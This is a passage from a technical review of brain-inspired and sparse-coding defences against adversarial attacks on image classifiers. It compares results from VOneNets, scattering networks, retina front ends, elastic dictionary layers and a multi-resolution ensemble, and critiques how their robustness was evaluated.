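Su and Kempe then asked whether a classifier needs the monkey data at all. They replaced the VOneBlock with the scattering transform, which the mathematician Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012. It has no learned weights and no parameters fitted to neurons. Its building block is a wavelet, a short burst of waves much like a Gabor filter, which the transform stretches and rotates to cover different scales and directions. For an image x it computes three kinds of output:

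S₀ = x ∗ φ

S₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

S₂ = | |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, φ is a blurring filter, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets of some scale and direction. Each wavelet consists of two sets of stripes a quarter of a cycle apart, and the vertical bars denote the square root of the sum of their squared responses, which is exactly the complex-cell formula. Blurring then makes the result nearly invariant to small shifts, but it discards the information about where within the blurred patch the wavelet responded. S₂ recovers some of this information by applying a second, coarser wavelet to the unblurred map of responses.

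With two scales and eight directions, each colour channel gives one map of the first kind, 16 of the second and 64 of the third, so the three channels of a CIFAR-10 image give 243 maps of 8 by 8 values. Su and Kempe added Gaussian noise of constant strength to these maps and trained the rest of the small network as before. The table shows their main results, with each network's accuracy on clean images and under two attacks at 8/255.

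| First layer | Noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | Poisson-like | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| VOneBlock | none | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Random fixed filters | Poisson-like | 68.26% | 0.07% | 11.26% |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.20 | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.10 | 56.27% | 20.74% | 39.75% |
| Scattering | none | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
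| Ordinary, with adversarial training | none | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

Under PGD, the wavelet scattering network is more than twice as robust as the VOneBlock, and it uses no neural recordings. It also comes closer to the robustness of adversarial training than most designs that never train on attacked images. However, noise of strength 0.20 lowers its clean accuracy by 30 points. At strength 0.10, its clean accuracy nearly matches that of the adversarially trained network, but it is 11 points less robust under PGD.

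The noise-free scattering network scores only 0.04%, even though its transform seems well suited to resisting small perturbations. Mallat designed the transform never to increase the distance between two images, but this limits only the transform's own outputs. The trained layers after it can still amplify small differences.

### When the standard test is the weaker one

In the last two columns of the table, every network with noise is more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is supposed to be the harder test. The VOneNet's accuracy is 27.57% under AutoAttack and 9.47% under PGD, and the gap for the scattering networks is at least ten points. This happened even though Su and Kempe used AutoAttack's special setting for randomised models, which also averages gradients. AutoAttack is harder for the networks without noise, with the adversarially trained network's accuracy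 falling from 31.49% under PGD to 26.18%.

The choice of attack changes the ranking. Under AutoAttack, the VOneNet appears slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network, and the scattering networks appear far more robust than both. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network is comfortably the most robust. Since any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, each network should be judged by its lower figure, which is 9.47% for the VOneNet, 24.84% for the best scattering network and 26.18% for adversarial training. The scattering figure may still be too high, because an attack that averaged more than ten gradients per step might lower it further.

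Su and Kempe do not explain the reversal. A likely cause is that AutoAttack's version of PGD keeps returning to the best point it has found. In a noisy network, one random draw of the noise can make a poor point look good, and the attack then keeps returning to that point. Plain PGD keeps no record of its best point and follows the averaged gradient. Whatever the cause, a high AutoAttack score for a randomised network is weak evidence of robustness.

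Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe a second problem with scoring randomised networks, which they call the "Nag Factor", in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. Suppose a noisy classifier gets an attacked image right 90% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times needs only one mistake, and the chance that the classifier is right all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A classifier that always uses the same noise gives the same answer each time, so repetition doesn't help. Most robustness scores count a single attempt per image, so they overstate a noisy network's robustness when attackers can try again.

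### What the noise does and what the filters do

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) offers a better explanation of a VOneNet's robustness than gradient masking, which would mean that the noise only interfered with the attack. Because of the noise, a single image produces a cloud of possible activations at the output of the VOneBlock, and an attacked version produces another. If the perturbation is small, the clouds overlap almost completely, so the later layers, which have learned to classify everything in the first cloud correctly, will classify most of the second correctly too.

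They checked this by training a linear classifier to tell the two clouds apart, using 5,000 noisy samples per image for the VOneNet. At the smallest budgets the classifier did little better than guessing, and it improved as the attack grew stronger and the network's accuracy fell. This explains why accuracy declines so steeply in the table of budgets. A perturbation at 8/255 is 32 times as large as one at 1/1020, so noise that hides the smaller one is unlikely to hide the larger.

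With more noise, the clouds of different classes begin to overlap as well. Clean accuracy falls steadily as the noise increases, while accuracy under attack first rises and then falls. Adversarial training instead teaches the network to keep the effect of a perturbation at roughly the same size from layer to layer. In a VOneNet, the effect grows much as it does in an ordinary network, but the noise masks it.

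Training with noise also changes the network itself. Dapello and colleagues built a speech-recognition network that identifies one of 793 words in a two-second clip, and added Gaussian noise to its model of the inner ear. When they trained the network with noise and switched the noise off for the attack, it was still more robust than an ordinary network. The original VOneNet had shown the same effect. Without noise, nothing random can mislead the attacker, so at least this part of the gain is real. Leaving the noise on raised robustness further, but that extra gain is harder to interpret because the noise may have misled the attack, even though the attack averaged eight gradients per step.

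Studies conflict on whether the noise must resemble that of real neurons, but its strength seems to matter more than its biological form. When Su and Kempe replaced the VOneBlock's Poisson-like noise with constant Gaussian noise, accuracy under PGD fell to nearly zero, and they concluded that the biological form was indispensable. Dapello and colleagues made the same replacement in VOneResNet50 and saw no loss. The results probably differ because Su and Kempe's Gaussian noise was always weaker than the noise it replaced. Under the formula above, the Poisson-like noise has a variance of 2.86z + 0.57, so its standard deviation is at least 0.76 even for an inactive unit. Su and Kempe's Gaussian noise had standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.35, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. Dapello and colleagues matched the average strength of the two kinds of noise, which makes theirs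 the fairer comparison.

The filters matter too, but without noise neither the Gabor filters nor the wavelets gave any useful robustness at 8/255. When Su and Kempe kept the Poisson-like noise but replaced the Gabor filters with random ones, accuracy under PGD was 0.07%. This test has the same weakness as the last, since the noise lowered the random-filter network's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points and may have been too weak for its larger activations. But with constant noise of 0.35, the network lost four points of clean accuracy and still scored only 0.04% under PGD. So adding enough noise to disturb the network does not by itself make it robust. The first layer also has to represent images so that noise masks the attacker's changes before it masks the differences between classes, and the wavelets evidently do this better than random filters.

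The direction of the noise matters for the same reason. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) made the noise strongest in the directions in which a perturbation typically moves a layer's activations. They measured those directions by passing clean and attacked images through a small trained network, then retrained its later layers with noise of that shape. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the network kept 54% accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD with a budget of 0.10, compared with 26% for noise of the same total strength but equal in all directions. Their methods section describes no averaging over the noise during the attacks, so both figures may be too high. Under ordinary PGD, adversarial training reached 74% and the shaped noise 57%. The method is also less of a structural prior, because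 the designer has to run the attack first to learn which directions need noise.

Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that robust networks don't need randomness. They took three defences that add random noise to the image and made each one reuse the same noise for every prediction. One of these, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With about five copies or more, the fixed and random versions were equally robust under PGD, so the benefit came from the voting. A defence that cleans noisy images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, dropped from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but using three patterns in turn restored the full score. They did not test VOneNets, which make only one noisy pass per image, but their results suggest that a designer could keep much of the benefit of noise and avoid the problems of measuring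 it.

### Corrupted images

The evidence for copying biological details is stronger on common corruptions, though the gains are small. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) tested whether the Gabor filters need to follow the distributions found in monkeys. They built two VOneNets with a ResNet-18 behind the filters. One had filter settings drawn from the measured distributions, and the other had settings drawn uniformly from the same range. They removed the noise from both, so only the filters differed. They trained the networks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, and tested them on the 15 types of corruption used in ImageNet-C.

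Averaged over the corruptions, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 22.1%, the uniform version 21.8% and the monkey-based version 23.9%. The monkey-based filters beat the uniform ones on every type of corruption and on clean images. Gabor filters alone therefore did not improve accuracy, and the gain came from choosing them in the right proportions. Barbulescu and colleagues attribute the difference to filters with very fine stripes and a very small patch, which respond more strongly than any others and dominate the uniform version. Monkeys have hardly any cells like them. The paper reports a relative advantage of 8.72% over the uniform version, or about two percentage points in absolute terms. On clean images, the monkey-based version scored 56.6%, against 57.7% for the ordinary network.

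V1 is not the first stage of vision, and the next step was to model what comes before it. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a fixed block that imitates the retina and the relay station between the eye and the cortex. The block first subtracts the local average brightness and divides by it, so that a dim scene and a bright one produce similar signals. It then applies filters that compare a small central spot with its surroundings:

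w(x, y) = exp(−r²/r_c²) − k · exp(−r²/r_s²),

where r is the distance from the centre, r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and the surround, and k is their relative strength. Three channels compare colours and a fourth responds to brightness only. In the fourth, a further step divides each response by the local contrast.

On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, the retina block alone improved accuracy by 12.3% relative to the ordinary networks, and the retina block followed by the VOneBlock improved it by 18.5%. If the ordinary network starts from about 22% accuracy, as in the previous experiment, the 18.5% relative gain is about four percentage points. The combined model improved on all four categories of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) and with both networks tested behind it. It kept about 96% of the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images.

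The gains shrink on full-sized ImageNet pictures. In the 2025 version, which also adds noise to the retina block, Piper and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet-C:

| Network | Clean | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 49.5% |
| With VOneBlock | 72.9% | 40.4% | 35.9% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 52.2% |
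| With retina block and VOneBlock | 70.4% | 41.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 53.5% |

Each added block raises the average by about one and a half points and lowers accuracy on clean images by two and a half. Most of the improvement is on noisy images, and accuracy on weather corruptions falls. Machiraju and colleagues found no average gain for the original VOneNet, with 38.2% against 38.1%. They credit brain-inspired networks in general with excellent results on fog and low contrast, but in their own results the VOneNet drops from 43.4% to 30.4% on fog and from 36.0% to 27.5% on contrast. Adversarially trained networks have the same weakness, but more severely. The one trained at 4/255 scored 7.0% on fog.

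Changing the training images helps far more. PRIME, a method that randomly distorts images during training, raised the plain ResNet-50 to 52.6% on ImageNet-C and slightly improved its clean accuracy. With the VOneBlock added to PRIME, the ImageNet-C score was 53.4%, and with both blocks it was 53.2%. The front ends still helped against attacks. Over twelve attacks, including the very weak ones, PRIME alone averaged 14.3% and PRIME with both blocks averaged 30.7%.

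Piper and colleagues also removed parts of the combined model one at a time. Without the VOneBlock, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 41.9% to 42.7% and accuracy under weak attacks fell by two points. So the model of V1 added little once the retina block was in place. Removing the noise from the retina block, and strengthening the noise after the VOneBlock to compensate, left the corruption score unchanged but lowered accuracy under weak attacks from 53.8% to 48.5%. This fits the other evidence that noise protects mainly against small attacks and that the filters account for most of the front ends' gains on corrupted images.

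### Does resembling the brain predict robustness?

A broader version of the hypothesis is that any network that processes images more like a brain will be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 image classifiers. They took scores from Brain-Score, a public collection of 106 benchmarks. Some of these compare a network's internal activity with recordings from monkey brains, others compare its answers with human behaviour, and the rest measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images. They attacked every network with AutoAttack at budgets from 0.25/255 to 1/255, kept small so that the robustness scores would not all be zero.

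Average similarity to neural recordings only weakly predicted how well a network resisted attack, explaining at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and was not significantly related to robustness at the larger ones. The engineering tasks were the best predictor, explaining up to 27%.

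The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Some that record V1 and V2 responses to textures correlated strongly with robustness, as did several that measure whether a network recognises objects by shape or by texture. Others correlated negatively. With 106 benchmarks, a few strong correlations will appear by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce so many involving texture. The V1 result also agrees with the observation that led to VOneNets, but it doesn't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust. Dapello, Marques and colleagues had also found that adversarial training makes a network's activity more like that of V1, so at least part of the correlation may arise because making a network robust also makes it resemble V1.

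Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven VOneNets in the collection, the models designed to test the idea, because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of VOneNets. The failure is poor evidence of an overestimate, since Su and Kempe ran AutoAttack on a network with a VOneBlock by using the setting for randomised models. Results from PGD with averaged gradients are much better grounds for doubting the earlier estimates.

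Even among the brain-inspired networks, whether robustness rises with resemblance to V1 depends on how one measures resemblance. Adding the retina block to the VOneNet of Piper and colleagues raised its accuracy at 1/255 from 30.4% to 38.8%. It also made the first layer's response properties, such as how cells react to the size of a pattern, more like those of monkey V1, raising the score from 0.754 to 0.826. But the score fell slightly, from 0.375 to 0.364, on the benchmark for how well the layer's activity predicts the responses of individual V1 neurons.

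## Sparse dictionary layers

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild patches of natural photographs from as few learned features as possible. The features closely resembled the striped filters of simple cells in V1. A network designer can therefore build in sparsity and let training find the filters, as sparse dictionary layers do. Their structural prior is that a few patterns from a shared collection, the dictionary, can describe any input.

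### Rebuilding the input from a few patterns

An ordinary convolution compares the input with each of its filters and passes on the responses. A sparse dictionary layer looks for a code z that rebuilds the input x. The patterns in the dictionary D are called atoms, and Dz is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by its number in z. The layer outputs the code that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed input. The second sums the absolute values of the code's entries, which pushes most entries to exactly zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In convolutional sparse coding, the atoms are small patterns that can appear at any position, so the layer keeps the assumptions of convolution and adds sparsity. Training fits the atoms to examples.

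Suppose the input is (1, 0), the dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and λ is 0.1. A convolution gives 1 for the first atom and 0.8 for the second, because the atoms overlap. The best sparse code is (0.9, 0), because the first atom accounts for nearly all of the input and what remains is too small to justify using the second.

In general no formula gives the best code directly, so the layer approaches it in steps. The standard method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA):

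z ← S( z + η Dᵀ(x − Dz) ).

The residual x − Dz is the part of the input that the current code doesn't explain, multiplying by Dᵀ measures how well each atom matches it, and η is the step size. S is soft thresholding, which moves every number towards zero by ηλ and stops at zero. Values therefore shrink to zero without the jumps that occur in the k-winners-take-all network.

To "unroll" the algorithm, a designer builds a fixed number of steps into the network and trains through all of them. With few steps, the result can be a rough approximation. In the example, if the code starts at zero and η = 0.5, it is (0.45, 0.35) after one step and about (0.54, 0.35) after two, still far from (0.9, 0).

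*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) describes a sparse dictionary layer as close to an ordinary one. If the code cannot contain negative numbers and the layer takes a single full step from zero, the output is ReLU(Dᵀx − λ), an ordinary layer with a negative bias. On this view, a standard network already does a crude form of sparse coding in every layer, and taking more steps should make it more stable.

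### Robustness to noise and a claim about attacks

*Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a layer works in a modern network. It replaced the first convolution of a ResNet-18 with a sparse dictionary layer that takes two steps of FISTA, a faster version of ISTA. The new network, SDNet-18, scored 95.20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.54% for the ordinary ResNet-18, and 69.47% on ImageNet, compared with 68.98%. It trained almost as fast.

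A theorem about sparse codes suggested that these layers would be robust. If a clean input has a sufficiently sparse code, adding noise and raising the sparsity penalty λ in proportion to the noise's size gives a new code that uses only atoms from the clean code. The new code also differs from the clean one by at most a constant times the size of the noise.

In practice the user doesn't know how much noise there is. Dai and colleagues estimate it from the residual, which grows as the input gets noisier. They add noise of various strengths to the training images, find the best λ for each strength, and fit a straight line that predicts λ from the average residual. The table shows accuracy on noisy images from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

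| Test images | ResNet-18 | SDNet-18, λ as in training | SDNet-18, λ adapted to the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 44.43% | 50.58% | 64.92% |
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 57.88% | 63.29% | 71.13% |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 62.16% | 67.11% | 71.42% |
| CIFAR-10, impulse noise | 51.72% | 54.13% | 57.48% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 22.73% | 24.98% | 29.16% |
| ImageNet, impulse noise | 17.38% | 19.12% | 22.01% |

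The last column overstates the method's advantage, because the ResNet-18 was not adjusted for the noise. The line differs between types of noise, so the user has to know the type in advance, and the procedure picks one λ for a whole set of equally noisy images. With λ unchanged, the gain is two to six points. Dai and colleagues tested only added noise, because the squared error in their objective suits it, and left out blur, weather and digital effects. The gain from the adapted network is smallest for impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

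They also reported robustness to attack. Under PGD at 8/255, SDNet-18 had 0.11% accuracy, hardly better than ResNet-18's 0.01%, but tuning λ raised it to 35.18%. However, they computed the perturbations on the network with λ = 0.1 and classified the attacked images with a different λ. This is a transfer attack on a slightly different network, and an attacker who knows the defence would compute the perturbations with the λ used for classification. The attack also seems to have been weak. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 29.47% accuracy, whereas the ordinary network on RobustBench scores 0% at that budget.

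In 2025 another group ran the missing test, computing the attack on the network with λ set to the same value used for classification. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell to between 0.01% and 0.13%, whatever the value of λ. Tuning λ still helped against random noise.

The theorem does not prevent this. It applies only to the exact minimiser, which two steps may not reach, and only to inputs whose codes are sparse enough. Even where it holds, it limits only the change in the layer's own output. The 17 layers that follow can amplify a small change, as they can after a scattering transform.

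Cazenavette and colleagues had tried to deal with this build-up of errors, which occurs when every layer solves its own sparse coding problem and inherits the mistakes of the layer before. Their method, deep pursuit, treats the whole network as one large problem and updates all the codes together, so each layer also receives feedback from the next. It also allows skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the following layers and which most modern networks need. On CIFAR-10, deep pursuit with skip connections was more robust than solving the layers one by one. But the networks were tiny, with four or eight filters in their first layers, and the only attack was FGSM. Most of the improvement came around or after the point where training accuracy levelled off. This doesn't rule out gradient masking, since a very confident network can give an attack poor gradients.

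Stricter work proves robustness instead of measuring it. At NeurIPS 2020, theorists published a robustness guarantee for a linear classifier applied to a sparse code. The guarantee holds if the atoms left out of the code are excluded by a clear margin. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that it takes far less computation than randomised smoothing. The demonstration used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify than CIFAR-10.

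### Limiting the pull of large errors

The group that broke the plain dictionary network also proposed a repair, elastic dictionary learning. They trace the weakness to the squared error. Squaring makes a large residual count far more than a small one, so an attacker who creates a few large errors can drag the whole code towards them. Their layer adds an absolute error to the objective:

(β/2)‖x − Dz‖₂² + ((1 − β)/2)‖x − Dz‖₁ + λ‖z‖₁.

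Each layer has its own β between 0 and 1, learned during training. With β = 1, the layer is the plain dictionary layer, and with β = 0, only the absolute error remains.

The absolute error is awkward to minimise because it has a corner at zero. The elastic layer gets round this by replacing it, at each step, with a squared error in which every residual r has its own weight:

w = 1 / (2(|r| + τ)),

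where τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer takes one step on the weighted problem and then recomputes the weights. This is RISTA, a reweighted form of ISTA:

z ← S( z + η Dᵀ[ (β + (1 − β)w) · (x − Dz) ] ).

For residuals of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, the third pulls on the code 20 times as hard as either of the others under the squared error, because each residual's pull is proportional to its size. The weights are 5, 5 and 0.25 (ignoring τ), and multiplying each residual by its weight gives 0.5 in all three cases, so the outlier pulls no harder than a small residual. At β = 0.5 the pulls are 0.30, 0.30 and 1.25, so the outlier pulls about four times as hard as either of the others.

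The effect on the code resembles replacing a mean with a median. Suppose there is no sparsity penalty, the dictionary has a single atom, (1, 1, 1), and the input is (1.1, 1.1, 3.0). The code that minimizes squared error is the mean, 1.73. If the code starts at 1, the residuals are 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, and solving the weighted problem gives 1.15. A second round gives 1.12, and further rounds approach the median, 1.1.

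It is less obvious why this should help against an ℓ∞ attack. At 8/255, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most about 0.03, which is too little to create large outliers in the image itself. Any outliers must arise deeper in the network, after earlier layers have amplified the perturbation. The inventors' measurements fit this account. The difference between the activations for clean and attacked images grows with depth in the plain dictionary network and is smaller in the elastic one.

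### Gains on top of adversarial training

The inventors replaced every convolution in a ResNet-18 with an elastic dictionary layer and trained the network with several forms of adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and the table includes two settings of it. PORT adds synthetic training images from a generative model. HAT adds examples with deliberately wrong labels to keep the network's decision margins from growing larger than necessary. The first three columns of figures show accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

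| Training method | ResNet-18 | Plain dictionary | Elastic dictionary | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.14% | 43.70% | 52.90% | 80.90% | 83.57% |
| TRADES, setting 2.0 | 36.40% | 34.90% | 47.20% | 82.80% | 79.85% |
| TRADES, setting 0.2 | 19.00% | 15.30% | 28.10% | 85.74% | 84.75% |
| PORT | 55.14% | 54.00% | 56.30% | 84.59% | 82.76% |
| HAT | 53.16% | 54.30% | 59.07% | 85.95% | 86.84% |

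Sparse coding alone contributes little. The plain dictionary lowers robust accuracy with three of the five methods, so nearly all the gain comes from the absolute-error term. The elastic layer raises robust accuracy with every method and also raises clean accuracy with PGD and HAT. On a harder dataset, where clean accuracy was about 50%, its accuracy under AutoAttack was four to five points higher than the plain dictionary's in ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers.

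The gains are smallest over the strongest baselines, and some of the baselines are weak. The gain of almost 11 points over PGD training only brings the elastic network level with the well-trained ResNet-18 on RobustBench, at 52.48%. Small choices in training have a large effect here. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that changing only the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved TRADES by about a point and returned it to the top of the AutoAttack benchmark. The comparison networks for the elastic layer used 0.00002, a twenty-fifth of the better value. The result with HAT is harder to dismiss, since 59.07% is slightly above the 58.50% of the ResNet-18 variant trained on synthetic images.

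Sampling error matters for the smaller differences. Nine of the ten AutoAttack scores for the dictionary networks are whole tenths of a per cent, as they would be if the test had used only 1,000 images. The standard error of each score would then be about 1.6 points, more than the gain with PORT. With ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 0.5, adding the elastic layer lowered PORT's score by 1.6 points, from 73.80% to 72.2%, and raised HAT's by 0.3.

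### Robust overfitting

Part of the gain with PGD training comes from avoiding robust overfitting, a problem that Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described in 2020. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The fall usually begins after the first reduction of the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network saved near the peak.

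The inventors trained networks for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, and reduced the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. For attacked test images, the table shows the highest accuracy and the average over the last five epochs.

| Network, with PGD training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.01% | 44.90% |
| ResNet-18 with early stopping | 47.95% | 47.69% |
| ResNet-18 with Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image | 48.23% | 47.12% |
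| Plain dictionary | 50.53% | 44.03% |
| Elastic dictionary | 55.66% | 54.94% |

The plain dictionary network overfits more than the ResNet-18, with robust accuracy falling 6.5 points from its peak. The elastic network starts as the same network and switches to elastic layers at epoch 150, after overfitting has begun. Its robust accuracy then rises well above the earlier peak and stays there. The plain network had the same learning rate reductions but did not recover, so the elastic layers must be responsible for the improvement.

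These figures also help explain the large gain under AutoAttack. In that comparison the ResNet-18 scored 44.35% under PGD, close to its final accuracy here and well below its best, so the elastic network was apparently compared with an overfitted baseline. Early stopping alone would have recovered about three of the eleven points. The elastic network's final accuracy under PGD is still about seven points higher than the early-stopped ResNet-18's.

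At the switch, accuracy rises on both attacked training images and attacked test images. Better generalisation would mainly narrow the gap between the two accuracies. A rise in both means that PGD has become less effective against the network, either because adversarial examples are rarer or because PGD is worse at finding them.

### Whether the gradients can be trusted

Larger budgets help to separate these possibilities. The next table compares PGD with AutoAttack on the networks trained with HAT.

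| ℓ∞ budget | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Elastic, PGD | Elastic, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 56.29% | 53.16% | 62.48% | 59.1% |
| 16/255 | 25.82% | 17.20% | 44.66% | 29.93% |
| 32/255 | 6.09% | 0.60% | 33.69% | 2.10% |

At a budget of 32/255, the elastic network classifies a third of test images correctly under PGD but almost none under AutoAttack. For the ordinary network, the gap between the two attacks is less than six points. PGD is clearly failing to find adversarial examples for the elastic network at this budget, although at the standard budget the gap is about three points for both networks.

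The revised version of the paper checks for gradient masking in two ways. One compares the software's gradients with estimates from tiny changes to the input. In networks of 3 to 50 layers, the gradients and estimates differ by at most about 0.15%. This confirms that the software computes the gradients correctly, but not that they help an attack find adversarial inputs. The k-winners-take-all network would probably pass the same check, because its gradient is exact on each small plateau.

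The other check uses BPDA, which here substitutes the identity for soft thresholding. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy hardly changed, going from 53.29% to 53.20% at 8/255 and from 12.45% to 12.44% at 64/255. At the larger budget, an attacker can change each pixel value by a quarter of its range, and AutoAttack had already reduced the stronger HAT-trained network to 2.10% at half that budget. Both versions of PGD are therefore failing to find adversarial examples that exist at 64/255, so their agreement there is weak evidence.

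BPDA also replaced the wrong part of the layer. Soft thresholding has a slope of 0 or 1 almost everywhere, much like ReLU, and gives attackers no particular trouble. The reweighting is a likelier culprit. It turns a residual r into r / (2(|r| + τ)), which is close to ½ for any clearly positive residual and −½ for any clearly negative one. The slope of this function is

τ / (2(|r| + τ)²).

If τ is 0.01, the slope is about 50 at a residual of zero, 0.4 at 0.1, and 0.001 at 2. The function is nearly flat except for a steep step at zero, so an attacker can learn little from the gradient about where the step is. The squared-error term still contributes some gradient, and the amount depends on the β that each layer has learned.

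The inventors derive the same expression as evidence of robustness, since it measures how much a slight contamination of the input changes the weighted residual. This influence is tiny for large residuals. But a small slope at one point doesn't show whether the function stays flat or jumps nearby, and for residuals near zero the expression gives a higher sensitivity than that of the squared error.

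Several attacks would suit this layer better. An attacker could hold the weights w fixed when computing gradients, or average gradients over many noisy copies of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did with k-winners-take-all. Transfer attacks are also promising, because setting β to 1 turns the elastic network into a plain dictionary network with the same atoms, which would be a very close stand-in for the original.

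The AutoAttack results at 8/255 are the best evidence that some of the gain is real. They include the gradient-free Square Attack, and for the PGD-trained network they are within half a point of the PGD results. But MeanSparse also showed a gain under AutoAttack, which an adapted attack then removed. No independent group appears to have published a re-evaluation of elastic dictionary networks. The inventors' claim that the structure "reliably" improves robustness therefore rests on attacks they ran themselves, on small networks that were also adversarially trained.

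### Evidence on shifted data

The inventors also report that the elastic network is more accurate than the plain dictionary network on images with several kinds of added noise. An absolute error should help most with impulse noise, where the plain dictionary gained least. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained the same way, and noise is the kind of corruption where dictionary layers have a theoretical advantage. Fog and low contrast would be a harder test, because they change the whole image smoothly and produce few outliers for the layer to discount.

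The elastic layers also slow the network. A ResNet-18 with 14 of them takes 21.94 milliseconds to process its input, compared with 7.82 for the ordinary network and 15.40 for one with plain dictionary layers.

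## Many resolutions at once: the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

The inventors of elastic dictionary layers combined them with adversarial training, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed to match the best CIFAR-10 models and beat the best CIFAR-100 models without it. In an essay from the same month, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Fort writes that adversarial training corrects mistakes one at a time, and he doubts that it can ever keep up with the number of possible images. Human vision seems to avoid the problem altogether, so he looked there for a better design.

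People rarely judge an object from a single sharp picture, because their eyes jitter constantly and everything away from the centre of gaze is blurred. The defence's structural prior is that an object's class should be recognisable at several resolutions at once, and that predictions from different layers of the network should match.

### A stack of noisy copies

The defence makes four versions of each CIFAR image, at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels. It enlarges the smaller versions back to full size and stacks all four, so the network's first layer has 12 input channels instead of three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly three to six times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

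Shrinking an image averages away its fine patterns. In the 4×4 version, each value summarises a block of 8×8 pixels, so an attack that raises half the pixels in a block and lowers the other half has almost no effect on it. An attacker can still shift the whole block by 8/255, but the 4×4 version has only 48 values to shift. A linear classifier that saw only this version would be about 7 times as sensitive to an attack as to random noise of the same size, compared with 55 times for one that saw the full image.

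But the network also sees the full-size version, and the architecture doesn't force it to rely on the coarse ones. How much it does depends on training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the CIFAR images. Only small learning rates made it robust, and robust accuracy peaked early and then declined. Networks with equally high clean accuracy could have high or low robust accuracy.

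### Predictions from inside the network

The second part of the design uses the intermediate layers. After training the network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan froze it and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, so that every layer made its own prediction. They attacked the final prediction of an ordinary ResNet-152 at 8/255. This fooled the last few layers, but most of the earlier ones still favoured the correct class. Attacks on an early or middle layer also mainly affected nearby layers.

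This suggests letting the layers vote, but the experiment used attacks aimed at only one layer. An attacker who knows about the vote will aim at all of them. If three layers respond linearly, with weights of equal size, and the best attack patterns against them are unrelated, the attacker can change each pixel in the direction that at least two of the three patterns share. The resulting perturbation agrees with each pattern at three quarters of the pixels and disagrees at one quarter, so it has half the full effect on all three layers at once. For a perturbation of 8/255, that is equivalent to attacking each layer separately at 4/255, and the last layer of the ordinary ResNet-152 lost its robust accuracy at around 3/255.

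### CrossMax

An ensemble usually averages its members' scores, which lets an attacker win by making one member extremely confident in the wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, CrossMax, borrows an idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a single extravagant bid does not set the price. Let Z be a table of scores with a row for each predictor i and a column for each class c. CrossMax has three steps:

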